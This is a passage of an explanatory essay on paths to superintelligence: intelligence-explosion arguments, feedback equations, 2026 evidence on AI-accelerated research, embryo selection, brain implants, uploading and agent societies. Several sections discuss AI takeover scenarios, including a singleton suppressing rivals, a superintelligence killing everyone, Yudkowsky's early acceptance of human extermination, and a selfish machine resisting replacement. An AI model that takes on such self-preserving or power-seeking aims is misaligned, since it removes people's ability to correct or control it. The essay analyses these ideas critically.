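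Since the companies compete, there could be several of these brains, each spanning the Earth, rather than a single planetary mind. Schneider also worries that services from different companies might combine into a larger system that nobody planned. Its behaviour could be dangerous even if every company had made its own part safe, because the safety measures might not work together.

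## Could one machine improve itself past everyone else?

A global brain would get its powers from the billions of people and machines in it. I. J. Good thought a single machine might be enough if it was good at designing machines. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a still better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He claimed that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and that the first one would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

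The argument shows that improvement could continue, but not how fast or how far. If every improvement were half the size of the one before, the total would never exceed twice the first improvement, however long this continued. Good (1962) had also noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design a much better one to replace itself. A machine with its own goals would have the same reason to worry about its successor as people have to worry about the machine.

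### Yudkowsky's seed AI

Good's intelligence explosion starts with a machine far beyond us. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in his 1998 comment on Vinge that it could start with a much less capable "seed AI", a program that can improve its own design. Each improvement would make it better at finding the next. He expected a slow first stage, perhaps a generation long, in which enhanced people and better technology speed each other up. Somebody would then write a seed AI in under a year, and the last stage of its self-improvement might take a fraction of a second.

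He was confident he could do it himself. In the email discussion that Finney and colleagues reproduce, he estimated that with a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project and as much computing power as a human brain, he could build a mind with superhuman scientific abilities within five years. He predicted that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. He never had those resources, so the estimate was not tested.

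Yudkowsky welcomed this outcome even if it meant the end of humanity. He couldn't work out what was ultimately good, but he thought much smarter minds could, and would then act on it. If they exterminated us, he thought, they would have reasons we would accept if we were as clever as they were. He therefore thought it was a terrible idea to build fixed goals into an AI. This view assumes that moral questions have true answers and that understanding an answer makes a mind want to follow it. Yudkowsky admitted that he could be "suicidally wrong" if morality was only what particular beings happen to want.

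Eliezer Yudkowsky came to reject his early belief that a superintelligence would automatically do what was right. *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) argued that designers must deliberately give an AI good goals. In 2008 he retracted the old belief in a series of autobiographical essays, including *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that companies grow AIs through training instead of designing them in detail, and that this process does not reliably produce the goals the companies want. He and Soares expect a superintelligence with different goals to kill everyone while pursuing them.

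Yudkowsky's view of such a machine's goals changed much more than his view of its abilities. In both 1998 and 2025, he thought people would be unable to stop it. His later argument also doesn't depend on a fast intelligence explosion, since a machine that took twenty years to become superintelligent could still have the wrong goals.

### The future as whatever the first superintelligence values

Nick Bostrom never shared Yudkowsky's early optimism. In a 1998 comment, he called it a mistake to think that a sufficiently intelligent being must adopt a worthy goal. He wrote that a superintelligence could devote itself to turning the universe into park benches, although he found it hard to see why anyone would build one like that.

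Bostrom then argued that the values of the first superintelligence might settle the whole future. Unless its creators make a serious mistake, it will have the values they give it. It will not change its most fundamental values, and its technology will let it rearrange whatever it controls. So the world will move towards whatever state contains the most of what it values, and then stay there. Bostrom called such states attractors. He called the general idea the "track hypothesis", because a civilisation that starts down one of these tracks can't get off it. Predicting the distant future therefore means working out what the most influential people will value when they build the first superintelligence.

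The hypothesis depends heavily on nobody making a serious mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares think that with present methods a mistake is almost certain. A mistake would still leave the world on a track, but one that nobody chose. The hypothesis also requires one set of values to win. If several powerful minds want different things, the result will depend on how they bargain or fight, and may not be the best by anybody's standards.

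Bostrom suspected even in 1998 that there would be no independent competitors. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes how an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use its superior technology to stop everyone else from catching up, and so become a singleton. A singleton must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its territory, such as taxation. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form one. But part of his evidence was the long historical trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international bodies, which is at least as good evidence for a world government as for a machine.

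### The feedback equation

A simple equation makes it easier to see what an explosion requires. Let A be the ability of AI systems at AI research:

dA/dt = g·A^(1+d)

The left side is the speed at which ability improves, g sets the overall pace, and d measures whether improvement gets easier or harder as ability rises. Each doubling of ability takes 2^(−d) times as long as the one before. The table shows three cases in which the first doubling takes 12 months.

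| d | Length of each doubling | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 times the last | 3.3 years |
| 0 | Always 12 months | 10 years |
| −0.5 | 1.41 times the last | 75 years |

With d = 0.5, the doublings take 12 months, then 8.5, then 6, then 4.2, and so on. Infinitely many doublings take a total of 12/(1 − 0.71), or about 41 months, at which point ability becomes infinite. With d = 0, ability grows like money at compound interest. With d = −0.5, it still grows without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

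Yudkowsky had published a more extreme version, which Hanson quoted in the 1998 discussion. In it, computers as able as people take two years to double their own speed. They then do the same work in one year, then in six months, and after four years their speed is infinite. This is the equation with d = 1. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback and did not consider it plausible.

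No real system can follow the first row of the table to the end, because at some point a limit will stop the doublings from getting shorter. The twentieth doubling would take about 12 hours and the thirtieth about 23 minutes, but training a large AI system takes weeks or months, and building a chip factory takes years. Even a perfect program needs some minimum amount of computing to do a task, computing needs energy, and no signal travels faster than light.

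We can't tell from the equation where that point is. If it comes after three doublings, the explosion produces systems eight times as able as the first ones. If it comes after twenty, they are about a million times as able. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Shane Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind, says that superintelligence would not be omnipotent, and that it would remain hard to predict when progress would plateau and at what level (quoted in *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*).

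The outcome in the table's middle row would also transform the world, even without an intelligence explosion. According to *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian account of an essay by Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind, the effective computing power available for AI has grown at least tenfold a year for a decade. Genewein's more cautious estimate is that the number of AI agents people can run will grow more than a thousandfold by 2030. The essay treats self-improvement as only one of four routes to superintelligence, alongside larger models, new kinds of AI and the coordination of many agents.

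### Do improvements get harder to find?

Robin Hanson's main objection in 1998 was that improvement usually gets harder, because people make the easiest improvements first. He thought people overlooked this when they imagined an engineer repeatedly trying to become 1% smarter. Students learn the most valuable ideas early, so each further year of school adds less. Factory workers improve quickly at first and then more slowly. Average IQ scores rose at a steady rate through the twentieth century. For decades, computers had made engineers far more capable, yet chips kept improving at the same pace because the design problems had become harder too.

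In the email discussion, Hanson added that the human population had tripled since 1930, but the time computers took to double in power had not fallen to match. He also doubted that doubling the number of computer researchers would halve that time, and asked whether anyone had figures.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, estimated that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. This supports Hanson's claim that the work gets harder. But over roughly the same period, the number of transistors on a chip rose more than a millionfold. If research ability had grown anywhere near as fast, it would have far outpaced an eighteenfold rise in difficulty. Diminishing returns prevent an explosion only if difficulty rises faster than ability. The disagreement is therefore over how much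 additional research a given improvement in machines makes possible, since a chip that is a million times more powerful clearly can't do the work of a million more scientists by itself.

Vinge took seriously the possibility that large improvements in hardware would bring only small improvements in software. To describe a future without a singularity, he invented "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. Every tenfold improvement in hardware would then add the same fixed amount of effectiveness. He didn't claim that this was true, only that analysts in 2050 might find something like it obvious in hindsight.

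Hanson also distinguished a one-time jump in output from a faster rate of growth. If thinking becomes cheaper, the economy produces more, but it doesn't keep growing faster afterwards. Yudkowsky answered that the machines that get faster are also the ones doing the improving. Damien Sullivan replied that this loop already existed, since engineers use each generation of chips to design the next. He expected it to go on producing exponential growth and saw no reason for it to become explosive. But that loop has always included people, who don't get faster. Taking them out might change how it behaves, unless something else in it is just as slow.

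#### Computing power and experiments

Experiments are the most obvious slow part of research. Suppose a project takes 60 days of thinking and programming and 40 days of waiting for experiments to finish. If AI does the first part ten times faster, the project takes 46 days instead of 100. If AI does it instantly, the project still takes 40 days, so even unlimited intelligence speeds up the work only 2.5 times. Max More made a broader economic version of this point in 1998.

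Experiments in AI research also need large numbers of chips, which are scarce. In Big Technology's *Far from RSI?*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, says that the company's computing power today depends on decisions he made in 2024, and that everybody in the industry wishes they had twice what they planned for. Even a brilliant AI researcher would be limited by the computing power planned two years earlier.

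But it could make better use of the chips that exist. It might choose more informative experiments, learn more from small ones, or find training methods that need less computing. Pichai thinks a shortage is partly good for his researchers because it pushes them to find more efficient algorithms. There seems to be plenty of room for such improvements. According to Genewein, the computing power a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year, while the efficiency of training algorithms has grown by a factor of three to six. An explosion soon would therefore have to come mainly from software, which can improve without new factories.

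### How strong is the feedback?

Forethought, a research group in Oxford, has tried to estimate the returns to software research. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden measure these returns with r, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research done so far doubles. They suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Progress then speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

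Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If twice as many researchers do twice as much research, r converts into the equation above as d = 1 − 1/r. The central estimate then gives d = 0.17, so each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last. The range gives anything from d = −1.5, a much faster slowdown than the one in the table, to d = 0.72, a faster explosion. They estimate a probability of about 60% that a software explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would fit in more than ten. These are careful guesses, and the width of the range is at least as informative as the central estimate.

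The futurist Ramez Naam is much more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest post from September 2026, he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects extremely fast progress compared with other technologies. He accepts that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and asks for better data.

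These estimates differ widely, but they are sensitive to small changes in assumptions when r is near 1. They also require a judgment about how much research an AI does, which is hard to measure while people and AIs work together. In *When AI Builds AI*, Newman, Khan and colleagues describe a similar split among experts who met in July 2025. Some saw the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation was coming, and others as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

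### What the AI companies measured in 2026

By late 2026 there was direct evidence from inside three leading companies, and it pointed in different directions.

In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a new model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed human work. The share that staff handed over completely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. People still chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out what had gone wrong in training.

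DeepMind also tracked its progress with an index of 92 tests. The index had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, about 30% faster than the previous rate of 0.091, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data therefore don't establish an acceleration or rule out a modest one. The new model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power. The overall assessment also relied on interviews with only 12 senior staff.

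By contrast, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times at the end of November that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the abilities of the company's models (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He may have been describing newer models, since Google released another one, Neon, that month. Both statements could also be true of the same period. If research keeps getting harder, as Hanson argued, AI might do more of the work while the overall pace stays much the same. But the October report deserves more weight for the period it covers, because it contains measurements, while the interview contains an executive's opinion about products that compete with those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

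Pichai's position is in between. In an October interview he said Google had self-improvement loops in various parts of model development, with researchers working alongside agents, but was "pretty far from the end state". Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* reports that he now considers the share of code written by AI meaningless, because AI influences all of it. That share was never a good measure of research speed, because if typing code takes up a tenth of a researcher's week, automating all of it saves only a tenth of the week.

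OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents succeed by themselves at whole research tasks. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. In separate questions, OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's computing power and how much of its staff they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of the computing power and 40% of the staff. These answers show how much researchers value the agents, but they don't measure how much faster the company's models improve.

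The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from a 2026 investigation of Anthropic by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR had unusually deep access to the company. Zvi Mowshowitz summarises the results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems helping to build better AI systems). METR estimated that AI abilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up, and saw no bottleneck or steep fall in returns that would prevent further acceleration.

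METR's result is hard to dismiss. Mowshowitz notes that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they were not just confirming what they already believed. The result also helps explain why outsiders had seen less acceleration. Someone who looked only at released models could argue that ability had jumped once and the pace had otherwise stayed the same, but the unreleased models made that much harder to argue. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, along with some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, so other researchers can't check whether the returns really are holding up.

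Even a confirmed doubling of the pace would not prove that an explosion had begun. Coding agents might double the speed of research once, as people learn to use them, after which it would stay at the new level, as in Hanson's jump. If d is positive, the pace should keep rising as ability does. With d = 0.5, for example, the growth rate should double every time ability quadruples. Testing this would take several more rounds of measurement, using the same index and adjusting for growth in spending on chips.

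### Fast feedback, a long lead and a single agent

The idea of an intelligence explosion in which one machine improves itself past everyone else combines three predictions that people often treat as one: the feedback from self-improvement is fast, one system gets far ahead of the rest, and that system acts as a single agent.

Fast feedback can turn a short head start into a large lead. If two companies follow the equation with d = 0.5 and one is three months ahead, the leader's systems are about 15% more able than its rival's at the start. They are four times as able when the leader's curve is three months from becoming infinite, and sixteen times as able when it is one month away. With d = 0, the leader stays about 19% ahead forever. With d = −0.5, the rival gradually closes the gap. So a short head start is decisive only if improvement keeps getting easier for long enough before physical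 limits interfere.

The calculation also assumes that the companies learn nothing from each other, but researchers change jobs, publish papers and copy successful products, and spies steal secrets. Anders Sandberg argued in 1998 that nobody would develop superintelligence in a vacuum, since there would be earlier prototypes and competing groups. To dominate, the leader would have to be far enough ahead to block rival projects, able to detect them, and willing to act even if desperate opponents fought back. The United States had nuclear weapons first but could not prevent others from getting them.

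Self-improvement can help a company catch up. In Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026), Kavukcuoglu credits it with helping Google regain ground on competitors. If every leading company has the same kind of self-improvement loop, all of them may speed up together, which would not necessarily be safer than one pulling ahead. Vinge imagined two countries with military superintelligence programmes, each convinced that the first to succeed would win for good. As each spied on the other, the race would come down to a few final hours in which both took enormous risks. He thought this might be one of the few ways technological progress could cause a real extinction.

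A long lead could also arise without fast feedback. A government might seize all the advanced chips, or one company might outspend the others for many years. Bostrom also allows that a singleton could form without a leader, if all advanced cultures came to share the same basic values.

The claim about a single agent gets the least attention. Yudkowsky's seed AI was one program rewriting itself, so it was natural to think of it as having one will. The loops that companies describe in 2026 consist of researchers, chips, data and very large numbers of agents working on separate tasks, so the company is improving its systems rather than one machine improving itself. I. J. Good expected tightly linked machines to work as a hierarchy, and thought that with close enough communication it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one machine or several. But communication only lets machines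 coordinate, and they could still have opposing goals.

A singleton need not be one mind, but Bostrom's argument requires its final decision-maker to keep the same goals. Good's remark about the selfish machine matters here because a machine that can't be sure its successor will share its goals has a reason to stop improving, or to improve only as fast as it can check the result. If it goes ahead anyway, the intelligence explosion may produce a series of agents with different aims, and the values of the first superintelligence would not determine the future.

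## Could the first superhuman minds be people?

If people became superintelligent, they would at least start out with human goals, which nobody can guarantee for a machine that redesigns itself. Vinge also thought that amplifying human intelligence would be much easier than building a mind from nothing, because humans already embody solutions to the hardest design problems. He was less sure that it would be safer, because humans evolved through millions of years of deadly competition, and he suspected that an entirely new kind of mind might turn out more benign.

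People might become superhuman by improving the brain's biology, by connecting it to computers or by copying it into one.

### Better biology

Embryo selection is the biological method closest to use. IVF often produces several embryos. A laboratory reads each embryo's DNA and calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants on a trait such as intelligence. The parents then choose the embryo with the best score to be implanted. They are only choosing among combinations of genes they already carry, since no DNA is edited.

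This limits what they can gain. As *Sibling variation in polygenic traits and DNA recombination mapping* explains, the genetic variance among full siblings is only about half that of the general population. A rough formula for the average gain in IQ points is:

gain = 15 × √(v/2) × k

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and v is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains. Dividing v by 2 accounts for the similarity between siblings, and k is how many standard deviations the best embryo in a batch is typically above the average, about 1.54 for a batch of ten. *Embryo selection*, an analysis on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, estimates that common genetic variants explain about a third of the variation in intelligence scores. That gives an upper limit of about 9 points for the best of ten. For a thousand embryos, k rises only to about 3.24, so using a hundred times as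 many would roughly double the gain.

Actual scores do worse than this limit. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), a 2019 study in *Cell* put the average gain at about 2.5 IQ points with five embryos and 3 with ten. In September 2026 the company Nucleus Genomics said its new score would yield about 5 points with five embryos and 7 with ten. Its headline figure of 14 points is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos, twice the gain over picking one at random. Nucleus tested the score on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry, using a verbal and numerical reasoning test. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* points out that polygenic scores partly reflect social circumstances. Siblings mostly share those, so testing them was sensible. But the main American association of fertility doctors still considers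 such screening unproven and thinks clinics shouldn't use it.

Even if Nucleus is right, 7 IQ points would take an average child to about the 68th percentile, far from superintelligence. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) expected selection alone to have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over 50 years.

A more powerful version would repeat the selection in the laboratory for several generations before anyone was born. In each generation, technicians would grow eggs and sperm from the stem cells of the best embryos, combine them, and select again. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* says this could theoretically raise a trait by several standard deviations, and describes it as a possible path to superintelligence. The main obstacle is deriving eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells. Another problem is that the scores come from ordinary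 people, so nobody knows whether they would still predict anything for a genome far outside the ordinary range.

### Connecting brains to computers

A brain-computer interface uses electrodes to pick up the electrical activity of nearby neurons. Software learns which patterns go with which intended movements, so a paralysed person can move a cursor by trying to move a hand.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the N1 implant made by Elon Musk's company Neuralink, which has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, compared with 96 channels on the older Utah array. Three people with quadriplegia had used it for a total of more than 4,900 hours. The best reported rate for controlling a cursor was 8 bits per second, equivalent to picking one of 256 equally likely targets every second. In one participant, some of the threads pulled back after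 surgery, and the company had to adjust its algorithms to keep the implant working well.

This is a great help to someone who can't move, but it is slow by the standards of the singularity. In 1993 Vinge thought even 100 bits per second would be very useful to stroke patients, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second. The N1 has one electrode for every 84 million neurons in the brain, although an electrode can pick up signals from more than one neuron.

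Also, the 8 bits travel from the brain to the computer. To make someone more intelligent, an interface would have to send results back in a form the brain could think with. Vinge doubted that putting a grid of receivers into a developed brain would work. He suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains would grow around a grid already in place.

A faster connection between brain and computer might not help for long. Vinge proposed letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments, to see whether they could beat either alone. For some years such teams outplayed the best programs, but then the programs improved so much that the human partner had little to add. The same could happen in other kinds of intellectual work if the computer keeps improving and the brain doesn't.

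#### Kurzweil's merger

Ray Kurzweil welcomes this imbalance. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that microscopic robots will enter the brain through its capillaries and connect the neocortex, the outer layer that handles abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. He expects this to begin in the 2030s. People would then think partly with artificial neocortex, which would give them new abilities, as the expansion of the natural neocortex did for their ancestors. The artificial part would keep growing while the biological part stayed the same size, and by 2045 human intelligence would have increased a millionfold.

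Nobody has built anything like these robots, and an implant with a thousand electrodes is very weak evidence that somebody will within about ten years. Also, if a person's intelligence grows a millionfold while the brain stays the same, the brain does only about a millionth of the thinking. Kurzweil would say that the rest is also the person, since it grew out of them and serves their purposes. But an outsider might see an AI with a human attached, and it would matter a great deal which of the two made the final decision when they disagreed.

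### Copying a brain

Uploading would move the whole mind out of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation from a simulation that only gives the same answers. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer very well, but if you asked about a childhood event the diary left out, it would probably make something up. An emulation has the same internal causes as the original, so it would either find the memory or report that there wasn't one.

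Technicians would first treat the brain with chemicals that preserve its structure, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with electron microscopes. No one could survive this. Software would then trace each neuron from slice to slice and find the synapses, where neurons connect, and people would correct its mistakes. The result would be a connectome, a complete wiring diagram. Next, modellers would need a rule for how each cell responds to its inputs and how its connections change with experience. Finally, a computer would run the model, preferably with a real or virtual body to supply sensations and carry out movements.

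Scientists have completed the wiring step only for small animals. The connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, published in 2024, took 33 person-years of proofreading. In September 2026 a consortium published the connectome of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which took 44 person-years and is the largest whole-brain connectome so far, according to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). The best result for mammals is a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, published in 2025, in which software found 523 million synapses. The same researchers had recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in that region while the mouse was alive.

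| Tissue | Neurons | How many times more the human brain has |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic millimetre of mouse cortex (2025) | 120,000 | 720,000 |
| Female fly brain (2024) | 140,000 | 610,000 |
| Male fly brain and nerve cord (2026) | 166,700 | 520,000 |
| Whole mouse brain (no connectome yet) | 70 million | 1,200 |
| Human brain (no connectome yet) | 86 billion | 1 |

The mouse sample is about 0.2% of the brain, and by January 2025 people had proofread only about 1,700 of its axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's signals. A scan of a cubic millimetre of human cortex produced 1.4 petabytes of data, and the first release included just 104 proofread cells.

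At the rate of labour needed to map the male fly's brain, a human brain would take about 23 million person-years, but costs are falling quickly, and a human wiring diagram looks possible, though expensive. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by one of the 2025 report's co-authors, cites a 2023 estimate that proofreading alone would cost $7–21 billion for a mouse connectome. The essay now puts the whole mouse project at about $100 million and five years, because of chemicals that make brain tissue swell, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and AI that corrects the tracing.

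#### What the wiring leaves out

A connectome shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly they affect each other. Researchers have to record living brains to measure that, and nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. The closest anyone has come is about 80% of the brain, in larval zebrafish. Zanichelli and colleagues expect wiring maps to stay well ahead of recordings, because researchers can slice a dead brain slowly, while light barely penetrates a living mammal's brain. Modellers of large brains will have to infer what cells do from what they look like, which no one can yet do reliably.

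The leading fly model shows that wiring explains a lot about how a brain works but also leaves a lot out. Philip Shiu and colleagues modeled more than 127,000 neurons from the female connectome, each of which adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. They adjusted only one number, the overall strength of a synapse. The model got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right, mostly about feeding and grooming. But its neurons are silent until stimulated, and it omits most of the chemical signals that change a brain's state. A person's upload with the same gaps would lack moods, among other things.

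In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had connected a model of a fly brain to a virtual body and produced several behaviours. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* notes that the brain model was based on Shiu's and that Eon had not released the link to the body, which was the new part. Eon hopes to emulate a mouse within two years. That seems very optimistic, since the essay's five-year estimate for a mouse covers only mapping the brain.

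Computing power is less of an obstacle. In 2024 a team at Fudan University ran a network of 86 billion simulated neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, at 1/120 of natural speed. The team guessed the wiring from a coarse MRI scan and used far fewer synapses than a real brain has, so the network had as many neurons as a human brain but was not a copy of one. Alexander Chislenko, one of Vinge's commentators, anticipated this problem in 1998 when he wrote that if we can model an insect and then get a million times more memory and speed, all we'll have is "a lot of very fast insects."

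### From one upload to a crowd

The first successful upload would be a single person, perhaps a volunteer who was dying. The second could be a copy of the same person, because once the file exists, another copy requires only the hardware to run it. Each copy would start with an adult's education and skills.

Hanson worked out the consequences in *The Age of Em* (2016), where "em" is short for emulation. Suppose an em lawyer earns $100 an hour and her computer costs $1 an hour to run. Whoever holds the file can profit by running more copies, until competition between them pushes her wage down towards $1. Employers would want copies of the most productive people, so Hanson expects most ems to descend from a few hundred humans. A typical em would think about a thousand times faster than we do. The economy might double every month or so, and the era might last only a year or two in outside time,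 though it would feel like a thousand years or more to its inhabitants. Many copies would exist for a single task and then end or retire.

The wage argument is ordinary economics, and it holds even if most people refuse to be copied, since copies of a few willing workers could fill every job. It is weaker if law can restrict copying, or if uploads own their files and limit their own numbers. Hanson mostly assumes that competition will overcome such limits. That is plausible in a world with many rival states and firms, but much less so in a world with a singleton.

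Each em is only weakly superhuman in Vinge's sense, but the whole economy of ems might count as a superintelligence. A route that starts by preserving one person could therefore end in a vast population whose members are hardly more intelligent than the people they came from.

### Is the copy still you?

Suppose a scan destroys your brain and a computer starts running the copy. It has your memories and believes it is you. If the computer then starts a second copy, that one has an equally good claim to be you. But the two will soon have different experiences and are plainly two people, so they can't both be you. It would also be odd if the first copy stopped being you because the computer started another. Tipler's simulated dead would have the same problem.

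The philosopher Derek Parfit responded that what matters is whether someone in the future continues your memories, character and plans, not whether that person is you. Two people could both do this, and someone could do it only partly. On this view, the question of which copy is really you has no deep answer, and you have about as much reason to care about either copy as about yourself tomorrow.

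Kurzweil prefers to avoid the problem by replacing the brain a little at a time. He doubts that a copy would be him if he were still around to meet it, but thinks a person could survive gradual replacement, as we survive the constant turnover of matter in our bodies. He also sees a puzzle here, since both procedures could end with exactly the same machine. If only one of them preserves the person, the difference must lie in how the machine was made.

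Upgrading a mind threatens its identity even if it is never copied. Vinge argued that a mind that never grew would, after a few thousand years, resemble a repeating tape loop more than a person. An immortal mind therefore has to grow, but he asked what fellow-feeling it could have, once it had become great enough and looked back, with the soul it started as.

Chislenko called this sort of change "death forward", because altering something beyond recognition looks much like destroying it, even if every alteration is an improvement. He considered the problem subjective and offered a subjective solution: "junk the outdated concept of static identity, and think of yourself as a process." This is sensible, since a woman of sixty has little in common with the girl she was at six, but nobody thinks the girl died. A person might likewise survive enhancement if it were slow enough.

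But dementia and the decay of a corpse are also processes, so Chislenko needs a rule about what has to continue, whether that is memory, character or a stream of experience. Under any such rule, whether patients survive an upload depends on what the procedure does, and thinking of themselves as processes can't change that. Chislenko could reply, with Parfit, that there is no further fact for them to be wrong about. That may be true, but he would have to argue for it, and patients have good reason to want that argument before they are scanned.

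### Can people still get there before AI?

In 1998 Bostrom thought the first superintelligences might be uploads if powerful hardware arrived while the software for AI remained very hard to write. Hanson relied on a similar assumption in 2016. He extrapolated from AI researchers' accounts of their own progress and concluded that human-level AI might take two to four centuries, which left plenty of time for ems.

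Capable AI has turned out to be much easier to build than emulated or enhanced people. AI agents already complete some research tasks by themselves, while the best brain emulation reproduces a few behaviours of a fly. A child born from an embryo chosen this year will turn 25 in about 2052. An Asimov Press essay describes a human emulation as likely "in the next few decades". Its author took up the subject partly to make AI safer, but is now less certain that emulation can do this because AI is moving so fast.

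AI may also bring these dates forward, as it already has by proofreading connectomes. But an AI that could do decades of neuroscience in a few years would probably already be better at research than any human, and uploading would then be a technology that it developed.

A long halt to AI development could let people become superhuman before machines do, and Yudkowsky has argued for using such a halt to make people smarter. The halt would have to hold worldwide for at least 25 years if the plan relied on selected embryos, and possibly longer if it relied on uploads. Without a halt, the first superhuman minds will very probably be machines, and any people who become superhuman after them will do so with the machines' help.

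## Could superintelligence be a society of many minds?

A population of machines could be superhuman even if none of its members were. Alexander Chislenko hoped for something like this in his 1998 comment on Vinge. His ideal future was a "free-market Society of Mind", a phrase he adapted from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who thought a mind consists of many simple agents, none of them intelligent by itself. Chislenko wanted the agents to trade. A market price reduces what people know about a good to one number, but in his "Hypereconomy" agents would also tell each other how useful a thing was for particular purposes. Other agents would coordinate them without coercion. He expected teams to form for one job and then dissolve.

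Chislenko meant this society as a goal, not a forecast. He feared that without deliberate work on such systems, people would end up with a "lop-sided and fragile super-Borg", a reference to the *Star Trek* species that absorbs everyone it meets. Unlike the global brain, which nobody designs, his society could be built on purpose, and people would not have to belong to it.

In the same discussion, Max More wrote, "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity." He argued that a superintelligence can't change the world by thinking alone. It needs money, experiments, and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, so it would mostly have to work at their pace. He expected progress to speed up a great deal, but continuously. The size of the increase would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed everyone else, and a lone one would make little difference.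 As evidence, he cited the computer, which businesses used for decades before their productivity visibly rose, because they first had to reorganise around it.

Vinge still expected a very fast transition, though he hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer. He also told another commentator, Gregory Benford, that superhuman beings would plausibly soon have their own infrastructure and not depend much on the people left behind. This answers More well where the partners a superintelligence needs can also be machines. A society of AIs could supply its own engineers, managers and accountants, but it would still have to wait for factories to be built and drug trials to finish.

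### From services to agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler worked out a detailed version that he called comprehensive AI services. A service does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources, and then stops. One service develops new ones. Once the services cover every task, the whole system is superintelligent, although no part needs long-term goals of its own. AI research can still speed itself up, because the services that design, train and test AI systems improve one another while people choose what to build.

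Drexler was partly right about how companies would automate research, but their products differ from the ones he expected. Companies found it easier to train one general model than many specialized ones, and the same model now translates, programs and answers legal questions. Customers also wanted agents that pursue a goal for hours without supervision, which Drexler had argued people didn't need.

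*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites Drexler as a precedent but replaces his services with agents. Its "patchwork AGI hypothesis" is that general intelligence, the ability to do any task people routinely do, may first appear in a network of agents that each lack it. In the paper's example, one agent takes an order for a financial report and divides up the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse them. The first then assembles the report, which none of the four could have produced alone.

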